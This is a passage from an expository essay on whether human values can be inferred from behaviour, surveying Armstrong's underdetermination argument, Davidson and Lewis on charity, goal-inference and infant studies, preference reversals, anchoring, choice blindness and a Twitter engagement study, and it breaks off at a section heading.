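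In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong shows how much these assumptions exclude. Alice is the poker player who stays in the hand, either to win her opponent's money or to flatter him by losing. We would expect to learn which from how she responds when he flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But Armstrong points out that an agent could want the man and still act like a money-lover in all these situations. She would ignore his flirting, tell her friends she was after the cash, and fold if she saw that he had the better hand. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, because people don't pursue love this way, but her behaviour doesn't rule it out.

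### Does agreement show that the assumptions are true?

If Armstrong is right, the sister's and the neighbour's agreement about what the woman wants is little evidence that they are correct, because they interpret her with the same module. Two thermometers from the same batch can likewise agree and both read two degrees too high. A hundred more observers would add little for the same reason. The woman's own agreement is better evidence, since she knows things about her deliberations that the others don't, but she too interprets what she knows with the shared module. Successful predictions don't settle what she wants either, since accounts that ascribe quite different wants to her can predict the same conduct.

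One reader of Armstrong's post compared values to the files on a hard disk. A physicist could in principle predict everything a computer does without mentioning files, so an argument like Armstrong's would imply that computers have no files. The reader proposed defining values by a rough assumption, such as that people's actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would. This is a sensible way to use the word "values", but it makes the assumption part of the definition. The approach also works better for files than for values, because everyone accepts what the file viewer shows, while the woman's friends might disagree about whether a missed gift was a lapse.

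Armstrong regards the shared assumptions as part of the definition of human values. He proposes extracting them from people and then using them to work out what anyone wants. A reader objected that, with more time and information, he might change his mind about what someone wants, so a method that copied his present assumptions would copy his mistake. This is a strong objection to treating agreement as a definition. A whole family can misjudge what a daughter wants and later admit it, which would make no sense if their agreement had determined what she wanted.

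The reader also argued that the assumptions are just as hard to identify as the values. Armstrong accepted that they are no easier, but thought both problems could be solved by looking at how people model situations internally as well as what they do.

### Davidson and Lewis on charity

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked what we must assume about people in order to interpret them. He imagined an interpreter trying to understand Kurt, who speaks a language the interpreter doesn't know. Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby. The sentence could mean that it is raining, which would make Kurt right, or that the sun is shining, which would make him wrong every time. To choose between these meanings, the interpreter assumes that most of Kurt's beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, an assumption called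 the *principle of charity*.

Davidson later extended the method to desires, using as evidence which of two sentences a person would prefer to be true. Since different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same preference, as in the example of the wet and dry years, the interpreter has to ascribe them together. Davidson used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to work out from the pattern of preferences what the sentences mean and how strongly the person believes and wants various things.

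In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He was asking what makes an interpretation correct, not proposing a method that anyone could use. Two of his principles matter most here. His rationalisation principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. His principle of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, which for Lewis meant roughly what we would have believed and desired if we had lived Karl's life.

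The two versions of the principle of charity treat mistakes differently. Suppose the woman reads a false report that the charity's director stole the funds. Davidson's interpreter starts by presuming that her beliefs are true, but can make an exception for an error he can explain. Lewis's interpreter expects her to believe the report, because most people would in her place. Lewis also applied the principle to desires from the beginning, while Davidson first applied it to beliefs and only later argued that an interpreter must find many shared values too.

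Davidson and Lewis also disagreed about language. Lewis worked out Karl's beliefs and desires first, then used them to work out what his words mean, so his approach can apply to an infant or a dog. Davidson thought an interpreter had to work out meanings, beliefs and desires together, and he denied that a creature without language has beliefs in the full sense. He also accepted that several interpretations could be equally good, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius are equally good temperature scales. Lewis held that if two very different interpretations met all the known conditions, we must have missed a condition.

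We could not work out what the woman wants from rationalisation alone, since she would be perfectly rational if she wanted to give only when reminded. The principle of charity counts against that interpretation because hardly anyone who had lived her life would develop such a desire. The principle is therefore the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. Davidson defended it by arguing that if we can't find a largely true and consistent set of beliefs in a creature, we have no reason to think it has beliefs at all. His argument is less convincing for values. A creature that skilfully collected pebbles and gave up food and shelter to get more would seem to want pebbles, however strange we found the desire.

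### Inferring goals from paths

Psychologists have tested whether people actually interpret one another by assuming that they are roughly rational. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, took the assumption from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On his view, we expect people to choose the most efficient way to get what they want, given what they believe. To infer a goal, an observer can apply this expectation in reverse, using Bayes' rule:

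P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal).

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that goal would take the path, and the second is the probability of the goal before the observer sees the path.

Suppose a walker goes around a wall that has a gap in it. If she is heading for A, going around is one step shorter than using the gap. If she is heading for B, the gap is two steps shorter. Assume that she chooses by the logit formula and that each step counts for 1. She then goes around with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, if her goal is A, and 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.12, if it is B. If the goals were equally likely at first, the probability of A is now

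0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86.

If the observer thinks the walker is careless, so that each step counts for only 0.25, the probability is 0.60. If the wall has no gap, she had to go around it, so the probability stays at 0.5.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, and that aliens could pass through gaps but not walls. The participants could therefore see all the options. The researchers didn't tell them how much each step counted against a route or how reliably the alien chose. The researchers' model assumed that this penalty depended on distance and that the alien knew the whole maze.

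People reasoned much as in the example. When an alien had gone around a wall with a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the alien's latest movements were equally consistent with both. Across 99 animations, people's ratings correlated at 0.97 with a model in which aliens occasionally change their goals, and at 0.82 with one in which goals never change. A simple rule that used only the latest movement did almost as well as the first model, at 0.96, because the two usually gave the same answer. The strongest evidence for the first model therefore comes from the animations with gaps, where its answers differed from the rule's.

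In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. This time the researchers told them that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". The level of reliability that best fitted the judgements (the weight on each step in the example) fell from 2.0 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest the new instruction may have made people assume that the aliens were more erratic, although looking back may also be harder.

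The third experiment comes closest to separating wants from mistakes. Twenty-three people saw an alien travel to a goal several times and then predicted its route from a new starting place. When it had made large detours through the same square from different starting places, they expected it to go through that square again, but they didn't expect this when the detours had no square in common. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with a model that allowed for an intermediate goal and about zero with a model that had a single fixed goal. People apparently treat a repeated detour as intended and an isolated one as a slip. But the researchers compared these judgements with their models, so the high correlations show how people infer goals but not how often they are right about real people.

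### Inferring tastes from single choices

Sometimes an observer sees only one choice, which may have several explanations. If Alice orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie, she may have wanted either. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people allow for such alternatives. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing the options someone had and the one they chose. One group saw choices between bags of candy and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for candy X. The other group saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged tolerance for shock X. The cards showed every option but did not describe anyone's tastes.

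The model assumed that people add up the utilities of the items in a bag and choose by the logit formula. Jern and colleagues illustrate it with candies that each have a 40 percent chance of being worth 2 and are otherwise worth 1. One choice changes the observer's estimate for candy X as follows.

| The person's choice | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| X and A instead of X and B | 40% |
| X and A instead of B | 45% |
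| X instead of A | 51% |
| X instead of A or B | 56% |

The observer learns nothing about X from the first choice because both bags contain it. In the last choice, the person passed up two alternatives to get only X.

The students' average ranking closely matched the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. The students agreed with one another less about shocks, where the average correlation between one student's ranking and the group's was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for candy. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, a rule based on a single feature of the choice did better than the model, but the best feature differed between students. Observers may therefore share fewer assumptions about how people choose between bad options than between good ones.

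Another experiment tested whether people expect others always to choose the best option. Thirty participants compared pairs of choices, including cases where someone had made the same choice once or several times. They took repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference. This inference is sound if people sometimes choose for reasons the observer can't see. If people always chose the best option, they would choose the same way every time, and the observer would learn nothing new from the repetitions.

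### Infants and the price of a goal

Infants may already make a simple version of this inference at ten months, when they have had little time to learn about people. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which 80 infants watched animations of a round character that could approach either a square character or a triangular one. In the first experiment, a barrier fell in the round character's way. It jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused a medium one, and it jumped the medium barrier to reach the other but refused a high one.

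Suppose it acts whenever the reward R is greater than the cost C. If the square was the one behind the lower barrier, then

C_low < R_square < C_medium < R_triangle < C_high,

so the triangle must be worth more to it. The infants then saw the character standing between the two with no barriers. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the one it had made less effort to reach, and for 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the character to choose the one it had worked harder for.

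The infants might have noticed only which jump was longer or faster, so the second experiment used ramps of different steepness and controlled for distance and speed. The third used gaps of different widths, so the character didn't have to climb higher for either goal. The infants again looked longer when the character chose the less valued goal. Over all three experiments, they looked for an average of 27.0 seconds at that choice and 21.6 seconds at the other. In every experiment, the character approached and refused each goal equally often.

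The animations had to show the infants the character's options, the difficulty or danger of each one, and what the character believed, because nobody could explain these things to them. The character looked at each obstacle before it acted, which suggested that it knew what lay ahead. In the third experiment, the infants first saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter. They saw no other evidence of which goal the character preferred.

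Other studies support parts of this account. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds when a character took the harder of two ways to the same goal and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. *Dangerous Ground* varied danger instead of effort by having a character make the same jump over trenches of different depths, and reports that one-year-olds are sensitive to the difference. However, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a larger replication by many laboratories, found evidence against the well-known claim that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill. Although that claim is different, its failure to replicate is a reason to want larger replications of Liu and colleagues' result too.

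Even if the result holds, it doesn't show that the assumption is innate. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants learn it by watching others and moving their own bodies, or have it from the start. They tested only physical effort, and infants may not treat mental effort the same way.

### When the person knows less than the observer

In these experiments, the observer could see everything the person or character was supposed to know, but in ordinary life the two often know different things. Suppose the walker who went around the wall had never noticed the gap. Her route would be no evidence of whether she was heading for A or B, but an observer looking down from a window who assumed she had noticed it would still put the probability of A at 0.86. If he thinks there is an even chance she noticed the gap, he should put it at about 0.61.

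People do take others' beliefs into account to some extent. In a 2017 study, Baker and colleagues asked people to infer beliefs and desires together. Participants watched a hungry student walk past one food truck to see what was parked behind a building, then turn back and eat at the first truck. People tend to conclude that he preferred a different truck and had mistakenly hoped to find it behind the building.

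Even infants may notice what an agent knows. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* repeated a study in which a toy moved from one box to another. When a rabbit knew about the move, infants spent 58 percent of their time looking at a rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbit wrongly believed the toy was still in the old box, they spent 57 percent looking at a rabbit that opened the old one. These preferences were slight, but they changed with the rabbit's belief.

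In all these cases, the observer could see what the person or animal had and hadn't seen, but the woman's friends usually can't do this with her. If a reminder got lost in the post, they may conclude that she no longer cares, and they wouldn't discover their mistake from her bank statements.

### When the person is unlike the observer

An observer who knows nothing about someone's tastes has to start from a guess, and his own tastes are an obvious one. In a 2013 study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky, cited by Jern and colleagues, participants' own attitudes to political candidates affected their estimates of other people's attitudes, even when those people had voted differently. Similarly, under Lewis's principle of charity, we should ascribe to another person the desires we would have had in their place. This is a reasonable starting point when the other person resembles the observer, but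 it can mislead him when they don't.

People from different cultures may also explain the same conduct differently. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. If the woman stopped giving, an American might conclude that she was selfish and an Indian that she had family expenses, and each might find that everyone in their own country agreed with them.

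Armstrong expects larger errors when the agent isn't an ordinary human. He thinks the aliens in *Star Trek* would be easier for us to understand than the people of seventh-century China, because television aliens are mostly exaggerated versions of modern humans. But even the people of seventh-century China are far more like us than some minds that could exist, including AIs and people who had radically altered themselves. Our empathy developed for interpreting people in typical situations, so it might give a confident but wrong answer about such a mind.

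People also misjudge when to use empathy. A reader of *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* described dehumanising people and treating objects as human as opposite errors. The reader also argued that people partly choose whether to empathise, since a torturer would find it painful to imagine what his victim feels. An observer may therefore misread someone quite like himself because he has a reason to avoid empathising.

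These limits also apply to any program that relies on its designers' judgement of what people want. Armstrong's example is software that detects clickbait, headlines that people click even though they don't really want to read the article. The programmers collect examples and adjust the program until its decisions look right to them. The program therefore learns the programmers' view of what readers really want, which may be accurate for readers like them and wrong for others.

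## Do people have settled values for choices to reveal?

Suppose the malaria charity's sign-up form suggested 30 dollars a month and the woman gave that, but she would have given 50 if the form had suggested 50. Since then she has given more after a pay rise and less when money was short. An observer could fit weights to this record and predict her next gift, but the weights would partly reflect the form designer's choice of amount. She may have had no view about how much to give until somebody asked her.

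### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If people have settled values, they should express the same preference however an observer asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

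In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with a single ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Over six pairs, the answers were as follows.

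| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Random slips can't explain these figures. Suppose each student has one true ranking of each pair but sometimes reports it the wrong way round, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Let p be the probability that the safe bet truly ranks higher, and call the four proportions a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Then

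p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)],

which comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, whatever p is. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. On average, the students priced the long shots 3.56 dollars above their average payoff and the safe bets 7 cents below theirs. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, people tended to choose the safe bet when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but the larger loss didn't affect their prices. A larger prize for the long shot raised its price but didn't make people more likely to choose it.

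In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and three chances to consider each decision. Six always reversed their preference after choosing the safe bet, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time and priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and be 150 points poorer.

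The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused. One student said that his assessment of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that patrons of a Las Vegas casino made the same reversals as students, even with bets that lose money on average.

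Many economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their studies as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Among other changes, they paid people according to their decisions and let them say they were indifferent. The reversals persisted, as Collins and James (2015) recount. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, made reversals less common by having people bid for the bets in repeated auctions.

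An observer would conclude that many of the students preferred the safe bets if he saw only their choices, and the opposite if he saw only their prices. Either record might look perfectly consistent on its own.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The effect of a suggested amount can be much larger than a reversal between two similar bets. In the 2003 paper *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy one. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

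But over 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than a lower-rated one. They apparently knew which product in each pair they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them in dollars.

The students might have been unsure how good the products were. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which people could hear before pricing it. In one experiment, 90 students listened to a sample and said whether they would hear it again for an amount taken from their social security number. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of three lengths. Students with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and those with high numbers asked for $5.76. The order of the noises also affected how much students asked for.

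| Length of noise | Average price if the shortest came first | Average price if the longest came first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups of students asked for more money to hear a longer noise, so an observer who saw only one group would find nothing odd. But their prices for the first noise hardly depended on its length. Students who started with 600 seconds asked for only $1.38 more than those who started with 100 seconds. Each group then adjusted sensibly from its first price, so the two groups asked for very different amounts to hear the same 300 seconds.

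Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would pay between 5 and 30 dollars for an average wine and between 10 and 50 for a rare one. The last digits of her number are 25, and for whatever reason she agrees to buy the average wine at 25 dollars. To stay consistent, she must then value the average wine at 25 dollars or more and the rare one at more than that. If she had refused, she would have had to value the average wine at less than 25 dollars.

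A simple formula shows why a consistency test can't detect the arbitrary part. Suppose someone's price for a noise lasting t seconds is

price = c × f(t),

where f(t) increases with t and c depends on the first number he happened to consider. If he remembers his first answer and keeps c fixed, he will never contradict himself, whatever c is. Doubling c doubles all his prices but leaves their order and their ratios alone. To discover that c is arbitrary, an observer has to compare people who started from different random numbers, or somehow return the same person to the beginning.

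In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers argued that people may not even know whether a familiar experience is pleasant. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading and others whether they would listen to one if paid. The first group then offered to pay, the second asked to be paid, and both named larger sums for longer readings.

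The size of these effects is uncertain. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the social security manipulation and found only very weak effects with common goods and none with simple lotteries. The threefold difference in offers for the keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how much a random number usually affects people. In the original research, when the 90 students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their numbers had no detectable influence on where they put it.

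### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also lose track of what they chose. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

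People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found that people explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, and others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling.

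The same group found this *choice blindness* with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents, and then had them sample their choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that other experiments have found the effect after accounting for people's attention and engagement with the task.

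None of this proves that the original choices were arbitrary. Someone may slightly prefer one stranger's face and forget it a few seconds later, and the woman would probably notice if her receipt showed a donation to a donkey sanctuary. But a mistaken belief about an earlier choice can affect later ones. In 2014 Johansson and colleagues reported that people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again. An observer who saw only the later choices would record a preference that the card trick had helped create.

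### Twenty-five choices from a thousand people

On the other side is evidence that most people choose consistently. Andreoni and Miller found few serious violations of GARP, the usual consistency condition, when students divided money between themselves and a stranger. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested for the same consistency in a much more varied group, an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

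Choi and colleagues had 1,182 adults each make 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, with the exchange rate between the accounts varying across decisions. A computer then picked one decision at random and paid the person the points in one of the two accounts, each equally likely to be chosen. Choi and colleagues scored consistency on Afriat's index, as Andreoni and Miller had. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove the violations. In an earlier laboratory study with students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though those participants made twice as many decisions.

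Choi and colleagues also report that people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower on average than those with high incomes, and that older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. Among people who managed their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. This association hardly changed when the researchers accounted for past income and other likely influences. The scores therefore seem to measure something that affects decisions outside the experiment, though the study can't establish that consistency makes people richer.

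Choi and colleagues interpret the scores as a measure of how well people decide. A high score shows that one ranking fits someone's choices, but that ranking may be strange. A person who always put every point in the left-hand account would score a perfect 1, even though both accounts were equally likely to pay and the left-hand one often gave fewer points. To catch such behaviour, the researchers scored each person's choices together with a mirror image of them, in which the accounts were swapped. The average score fell to 0.733. They also acknowledge that someone may follow a simple rule because the problem is too complicated, in which case the ranking that fits her choices may not be her real one.

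The Dutch results are compatible with coherent arbitrariness. Each person made all 25 decisions in one sitting, and the decisions all took the same form, so a person could have settled on a way of dividing the points in the first few rounds and kept to it.

### Choices people take back

Asking people which choices they stand by gives another kind of evidence. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explained six principles of consistent choice to laboratory participants. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Participants could let a principle make the relevant choices for them or make those choices themselves, and either option could affect their pay. They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the principles. Whenever participants broke a principle they had adopted, the researchers showed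 them the conflict and let them change the choice, drop the principle, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

On average, about 85 percent of participants adopted each principle. The researchers also offered reversed principles, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A", and only about 10 percent adopted those, so most people weren't just accepting any rule they were offered. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, 60 percent adopted all six genuine principles.

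People who adopted a principle broke it about as often as participants who had preferred to choose for themselves. When the adopters saw that their lottery choices conflicted with the principle, they changed the choices in 47 percent of cases, gave up the principle in 13 percent, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third.

The 47 percent suggests that people see many of their own inconsistencies as mistakes. An observer who counted every choice equally would give these mistakes as much weight as the choices people stand by. But a revised choice shows only that the person wants to obey the principle, and there is often more than one way to do that. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing any one of the three choices removes the cycle, so the principle alone doesn't determine which one to reverse.

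Revision may also be partly a response to pressure. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both of the main ways to study the question involve some "education" or "preaching". In a shorter online version of their experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who scored lower on a test of careful thinking were more likely to revise their choices to make them consistent. They may have made more careless errors initially or been more willing to do what seemed to be expected.

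### Made, found or uncovered?

Many psychologists, including Slovic, hold that people *construct* preferences when they have to express them. The experiments with bets and noises fit this view well. But the strongest form of the view can't explain why nearly all the business students preferred the keyboard to the trackball, or why the anchors didn't change where people ranked the noise among other annoyances. A more plausible version is that people start with rough rankings and wide ranges, and fill in the details when they have to answer a question.

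Someone who defines values by decisions could welcome this. If valuing is deciding, we would expect the woman to have had no exact value for the charity's work until she decided what to give. Worley's suggestion that preferences come after decisions describes the noise experiments quite well. But a defender of the view still has to say which decisions count. The woman's actual gifts form a neat pattern, but if we also count what she would have given after seeing a different form, her decisions no longer give a single answer about the right amount.

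Plott proposed in 1996 that people *discover* preferences they already have. They may choose badly in unfamiliar situations, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, they find out what they want. If so, people who start from different random numbers should end up with the same prices. The auctions that reduced preference reversals seem to support him. But Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in those auctions adjusted their bids to the market price, so they may have been learning from one another instead of finding out what the bets were worth to them.

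Ariely and colleagues tested this with auctions in which 53 students competed to be paid for hearing the noise. Over nine rounds, bids within each group grew closer together, but groups that had started from 10 cents didn't approach groups that had started from a dollar. The average payment for a noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice, but it isn't clear what the students would have learned from more, since they already knew how the noise sounded. It is more plausible that people discover their values when experience can correct a choice, as when a man finds out that he dislikes a long commute. The woman never sees the children her gifts help, so after a year of giving 30 dollars she may have learned nothing about whether 50 would suit her better.

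Other researchers hold that people have settled preferences beneath their errors, and that an observer can recover them by correcting for inattention, poor memory and faulty reasoning. The best evidence for this view is the choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants took back. If the view is right, people who correct their errors should reach the same answer wherever they started. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only whether people would restore consistency, which doesn't show that they would reach the same answer, because a person can be consistent at 16 dollars or at 56.

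Each of these accounts is probably right about some decisions. People already dislike pain before an experimenter asks them about it, but few have already settled on how much they would want to be paid to listen to ten minutes of noise.

### Rankings that hold in every frame

An observer might try to avoid the dispute by using only the preferences that stay the same however the choice is presented. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed this in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They distinguish the options a person has from the *frame*, the features of the situation that may affect her choice but don't bear on how good the options are for her. The frame includes things like the order of a list or the amount suggested on a form. In their main definition, option x ranks above option y if she never chooses y when x is available, in any frame.

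Suppose the woman can give 50 dollars, 30 dollars or nothing, and would rank these options as follows after reading each of three forms. In each frame, she picks the highest-ranked gift on the menu.

| Frame | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form suggests 50 dollars | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| The form suggests 30 dollars | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| The form opens with a confusing note about fees | 30 | 0 | 50 |

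If the observer considers only the first two frames, he can say that both gifts rank above giving nothing, but he can't rank 50 dollars against 30. When he adds the third, he also loses the ranking of 50 dollars above nothing, because in that frame she would choose nothing over 50. Only the ranking of 30 dollars above nothing remains. Adding a frame can never restore a ranking, so an observer who considers many frames may end up with very few rankings.

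The rankings that survive can still be useful. A friend who must give on her behalf knows that he should give something, but not whether to give 30 dollars or 50. Similarly, suppose someone would pay up to 16 dollars for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to 56 after seeing a high one. The keyboard ranks above 10 dollars and below 60, but has no ranking against 40. If the same person would take the keyboard over the trackball in every frame, that ranking survives too. The rule tends to keep the rankings that seemed stable in the experiments and to discard the exact exchange rates that a logit model would estimate.

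Bernheim and Rangel also allow the observer to ignore some choices if he has evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the woman took the note about fees to mean that the charity would keep any gift above 30 dollars, he could ignore her choices in that frame, and 50 dollars would again rank above nothing. But he needs to know what she believed about the fees, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that he can't separate her mistakes from her values by observing choices alone. He also has to decide what counts as a frame. If she takes a suggested amount as information about what the charity needs, it is relevant to how good the options are, so the two forms give her different choices.

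### A rational agent inside the person?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the search for preferences underneath errors. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that much of behavioural economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts the person's choices. Economists then try to work out what the agent would choose without the distortion. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

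Their main example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has unlimited attention, memory, self-control and reasoning ability. SuperReasoner sees everything on the counter and knows exactly what cake does to his health, but he may still feel more like cake when it is at the front. If he does, this involves no mistake in logic or false belief, so removing Joe's errors wouldn't leave a single preference between cake and fruit.

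This is a strong objection to the assumption that correcting a person's errors would make them consistent. Someone could know all the facts, reason well about them and still be inconsistent, unless good reasoning includes ignoring where the cake is. Requiring Joe to ignore that would be a further judgement about what should matter to him, like Broome's rule about which differences between options it is rational to care about.

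The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado cream, is an easy case. We can say he didn't want a spoonful of wasabi because he would have refused it had he known what it was. We don't need to assume that he has a complete and consistent ranking of everything on the table. Likewise, when someone in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment sees that he has broken his own principle and changes his choice, he makes the correction himself.

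The reply works for errors like these, where the person has a false belief or would recognise the mistake. It doesn't help with Joe if he knows where the cake is and that its position affects him, and is content with that. Likewise, if the woman knows that she gives whatever amount the form suggests and doesn't mind, correcting her mistakes won't help her friend decide whether to send 30 dollars or 50.

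## What do words, reasons and other evidence add?

A friend who can't tell from the woman's gifts whether to send 30 dollars or 50 could ask her. Her answer would be a *stated preference*, one that a person reports rather than shows in a choice. Economists have usually trusted revealed preferences more, because people don't always do what they say, and may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. But choices can mislead an observer too, and what people say might correct the mistake. Social media companies keep unusually detailed records of what people choose, so researchers have compared those records with what users say they want.

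### What Twitter users said they wanted

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets mainly by predicting how each user would react to them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. This treats a reaction as a revealed preference for the tweet. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this assumption by asking users what they wanted to see. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

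Twitter users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. The ranked political tweets expressed far more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and the ranked tweets as a whole left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their posts. An observer who knew only how long people stayed would conclude that they preferred the ranked version.

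Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking. Hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents. This may be because the pool of tweets was small and Twitter had selected half of it for engagement. It may also be what people want after thinking about it, in which case they are no more open to opposing views on reflection than when they click.

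The study doesn't prove that the answers are more accurate than the clicks. Someone may say she doesn't want angry tweets because she feels she shouldn't, yet be glad to know what her opponents are doing. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Why more use can mean less value

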